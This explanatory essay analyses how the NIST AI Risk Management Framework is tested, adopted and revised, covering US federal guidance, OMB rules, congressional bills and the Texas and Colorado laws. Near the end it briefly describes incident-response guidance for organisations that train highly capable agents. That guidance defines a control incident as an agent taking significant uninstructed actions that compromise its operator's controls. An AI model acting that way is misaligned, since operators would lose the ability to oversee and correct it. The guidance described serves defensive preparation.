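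The article quotes only NIST's press release. NIST's *FAQs* add that NIST will publish the results, does not endorse any product it tests, and will accept very few additional tests and models in the first phase. NIST also warns there that a score on these tasks should not be expected to hold for new data. Federal buyers most needed to know about this limitation, because a vendor could easily put a good AITE result in a sales presentation. Kelley had no results to report because testing was due to start the following month, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

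If the benefits agency chose the model with the best AITE scores, it would know that the model reads certain images well, but not how accurately it answers questions about housing rules. A better test, built from real claimants' questions, might show that the chatbot gives four wrong answers in every hundred, a figure that would belong under the framework's Measure function. The rest of the framework is meant to help the agency decide whether that error rate is acceptable, who is responsible for mistakes and how a claimant can challenge one. Because following the framework produces no score, two agencies that had both used it would still need a common test to compare their chatbots' accuracy.

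## Reports on adoption by agencies, Congress and industry

NIST wanted organisations to adopt the framework, but a reporter could truthfully describe several different things as growing adoption. The director of the agency with the benefits chatbot could praise the framework in a speech. Her staff could work through its subcategories before launch. Congress or the White House could order them to do so, and a state could give the chatbot's supplier some protection in court for having followed NIST's advice. Only the staff's work would make the chatbot less likely to turn away a woman who qualifies.

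### Support and the Homeland Security guidance

Statements of support are the easiest kind of adoption to document, because organisations announce them. In July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, Microsoft separately promised to implement NIST's framework broadly. This was more useful than general praise because anyone can later ask Microsoft what it did, although the answer would come from Microsoft itself.

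Kelley's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (Defense One, 2024) covers a similar effort to win support for a different document, the voluntary guidance that the Department of Homeland Security published on 14 November 2024 for services such as water and electricity. The department divided the work among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. In Kelley's example, to secure the environment an AI system runs in, a developer manages access to its models and data, while an infrastructure operator secures its existing IT.

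She quotes only Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, speaking on a press call. He called the guidance "descriptive and not prescriptive" and a "living document", the phrase NIST had used for its own framework. He expected members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, who had helped write the guidance, to promote it in their industries. He also said that wide adoption "could ward off precipitous regulation", a motive that nobody in Kelley's launch report on the NIST framework had mentioned.

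Kelley should have quoted a critic in response to that remark, but she doesn't. A company might endorse guidance mainly to avoid legislation, in which case its endorsement would be weak evidence that it planned to change anything. Kelley could have quoted EPIC, which had already argued that voluntary guidance without oversight gives organisations too little reason to act. She does warn that the incoming Trump administration might change AI policy.

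She also calls the board "internal", which is misleading because its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The department was taking advice from some of the companies it was advising. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* is clearer about the dependence on industry and states at the top that it was up to companies to adopt the guidelines. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, and the plan to spread the guidance through the board lost its official backing.

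Kelley's article does not mention NIST. The law firm blog Alston Privacy places the guidance in a series of federal documents that includes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Biden's 2023 executive order. The department had a more direct connection to NIST through guidelines it issued seven months earlier.

### Use in practice

Biden's order required Homeland Security to incorporate the NIST framework, where appropriate, into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. The department published them in April 2024 and organized its advice under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, the guidelines cover both attacks that use AI, such as AI-assisted social engineering, and attacks on AI systems.

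In this documented case, an agency used the framework under an order to do so. Officials found the four functions workable as a structure for advice about pipelines and power grids, although NIST did not write the framework specifically for those sectors. The case is weaker evidence about what operators do, because a water company might read the guidelines and rename its existing risk committee without changing its software.

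NIST refers readers to a "Use Case" page in its online resource centre for evidence from individual organisations. The examples can show a newcomer what using the framework involves, but not how common it is, because organisations that did well with it have more reason to publish their stories than those that gave up. There is also no list of users from which to draw a fair sample, since organisations don't have to register with NIST before using the framework.

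*Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (NIST, 2023) encourages users to evaluate periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risk. The benefits agency could do this fairly cheaply by recording the chatbot's rate of wrong eligibility answers, noting which changes staff made because of the framework, and measuring the rate again. A fall from eight wrong answers in a hundred to four would be more informative than a statement of support, but it would not prove that the framework caused the improvement, because the vendor might have supplied a better model in the meantime.

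In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The finished profile is meant to direct operators to specific practices, which could make adoption easier to check. For example, it is easier to confirm that a water company has tested a manual override than that it has "adopted the AI RMF".

### White House rules for federal agencies

The White House has required agencies to manage risk in many federal uses of AI, but has not required them to follow the whole NIST framework. Its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the first rules in a March 2024 memorandum, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had to follow minimum practices, including impact assessments and real-world testing, for AI that affected people's safety or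 rights. OMB encouraged them to add practices from other sources, such as the NIST framework. Existing federal policies on privacy, cybersecurity and IT still applied.

The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). According to AGORA's summary, its requirements include an AI strategy, a chief AI officer and risk management for "high-impact" uses. Brookings found that OMB had kept the chief AI officers, their interagency council, the governance boards and the inventories of AI uses. At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024.

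The main simplification merged the separate safety and rights categories into one. Quinn Anex-Reis, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that this would probably be "significantly easier" for agencies because they had only one determination to make. He saw more overlap with the Biden rules than he had expected, but also "important things left out".

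That single determination could still be difficult for the benefits chatbot. OMB treats a use as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and a federal agency might reason that its chatbot only provides information while caseworkers make the decisions. The agency would do better to treat the chatbot as high-impact, because if a wrong answer stops a woman from applying, no caseworker will decide her case and the effect on her is the same as a refusal.

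According to a Nextgov/FCW report partly reposted by PubKGroup, advocacy organisations were watching how the administration would carry out the 2025 memoranda. The repost shows no byline, so the report cannot be credited to Kelley. Defense One's archive has a partial selection of her stories, with none on these rules, company commitments, the bills described below or the revision ordered in 2025. She may have covered any of them for Nextgov/FCW.

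### Bills to bind agencies to the framework

Members of Congress have tried three times to go further than OMB and require agencies to use the framework itself. Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act in November 2023. Under their bill, NIST would have written guidance on how agencies should apply the framework, and OMB would then have required agencies to build the framework into their risk management. The bill also covered purchasing, so it would have affected contractors selling AI to the government.

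In January 2024, Axios (2024) obtained a copy of the House companion, sponsored by Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republicans Zach Nunn and Marc Molinaro. Axios reported that industry groups and academics supported the measure, arguing that the government should set a good example for other users of AI and that a common framework would standardize practice. Industry had an interest in a common framework because a contractor would rather prepare one set of documents than a different set for each agency. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

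Lieu, Nunn and Beyer tried again on 14 May 2026 with H.R. 8819, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*. In *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, Will (2026) reports for FedScoop that the bill would require agencies to use the framework and develop guidelines. Agencies would also work with NIST on further consistent standards, according to the opening of her article in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then.

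Because users may choose among the framework's subcategories, a law that only required agencies to use it would let them pick the easy ones. The supporting guidance is therefore the more important part of these bills. If it only required agencies to document their "alignment" with the framework, they could probably comply by hiring a consultant. An inspector could, however, check whether agencies had followed a requirement to test eligibility answers against caseworkers' decisions and publish the error rate.

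### State laws that reward use

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a legal benefit to companies that follow NIST's guidance. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised risk management framework. The penalty for a violation that cannot be cured may reach $200,000.

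The defence is a narrow incentive because much of the Act concerns intentional conduct, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully, which a company that manages its risks carefully is unlikely to do. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a broader incentive. As passed, it covered unintended discrimination in decisions about matters such as housing and jobs, and a company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself partly by showing that it complied with the AI RMF. But lawmakers postponed the Colorado Act before it was due to take effect.

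These laws partly address EPIC's complaint that organisations have no incentive to spend money on the framework. They also change what companies want from it, because a company preparing for a lawsuit needs records that will persuade a judge. Its lawyers may care more about a complete file than about a difficult test that could reveal problems. Texas limits this problem somewhat by tying the defence to discovering a violation, so a company that never looks for violations cannot use it.

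### The revision ordered in 2025

Any changes NIST makes to a document also affect state laws that refer to its latest version. In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The instruction appears in a part of the plan about free speech and American values. The administration argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that AI bought by federal agencies should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". This reasoning is strongest on misinformation, because people disagree about what the word covers, and a company that follows government advice on managing it might suppress lawful opinions. A measurement agency also needs the trust of officials in both parties, which is harder to keep if one party regards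 its vocabulary as partisan.

One objection is that deleting the name of a risk does not remove the risk. A chatbot that invents a housing regulation does the same harm whatever NIST calls the result, and training a large model still uses as much electricity. Another is that Tabassi wanted the framework to supply a common language, and developers in other countries will have less reason to adopt that language if each new president can order words removed. The free speech argument also does little to explain the removal of references to climate change, since asking a company to record its energy use does not restrict what anyone may say.

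How much NIST has to change depends on how broadly it reads the instruction. The executive summary in NIST's web edition of the 2023 framework refers to the environment, sustainability and "inequitable" outcomes but uses none of the terms in the instruction. The clearest target is a category under Govern under which organisations should prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce managing AI risk. If NIST cut only that category and kept the subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias, the framework would still give the benefits agency a reason to compare errors for English and Spanish speakers. It would no longer do so if NIST treated fairness testing as a form of DEI and cut the subcategory too.

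NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction. Its web edition carries a notice that a revised version is "in progress". Deleting a few phrases should take much less than the eighteen months NIST spent drafting the original, so it may be planning a wider update or have prioritized other work. For now, version 1.0 remains the current framework, including the passages the White House wants removed.

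### "Super intelligence" and the framework's name

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), has not changed the framework's name so far. The menu on NIST's renamed topic page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", although Giella reports that the president has called people who do not use the new term "the enemy".

NIST's newer documents do use the new wording. Its bulletin of 22 October, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), lists "super intelligence" beside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of technology risk. That month NIST and two security agencies also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an "SI control incident"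 as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The introduction names NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework as a foundation and does not mention the AI RMF, which suggests that the Cybersecurity Framework was the more practical starting point for handling incidents.

A November draft is the best hint of what may happen to the AI RMF. NIST (2026) announced a new edition of its report on attacks against machine learning systems as an "SI report" numbered SP 2400-102. The previous edition was NIST AI 100-2, in the same series as the framework, NIST AI 100-1. A revised framework could therefore get a new number and title.

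Changing the titles of NIST's documents could cause some trouble for laws that cite them by name. The Texas Act, for example, cites the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile". If NIST reissued that profile as guidance on super intelligence, a company in Texas would have to argue in court that the new document was still the most recent version of the profile, though it would probably succeed.
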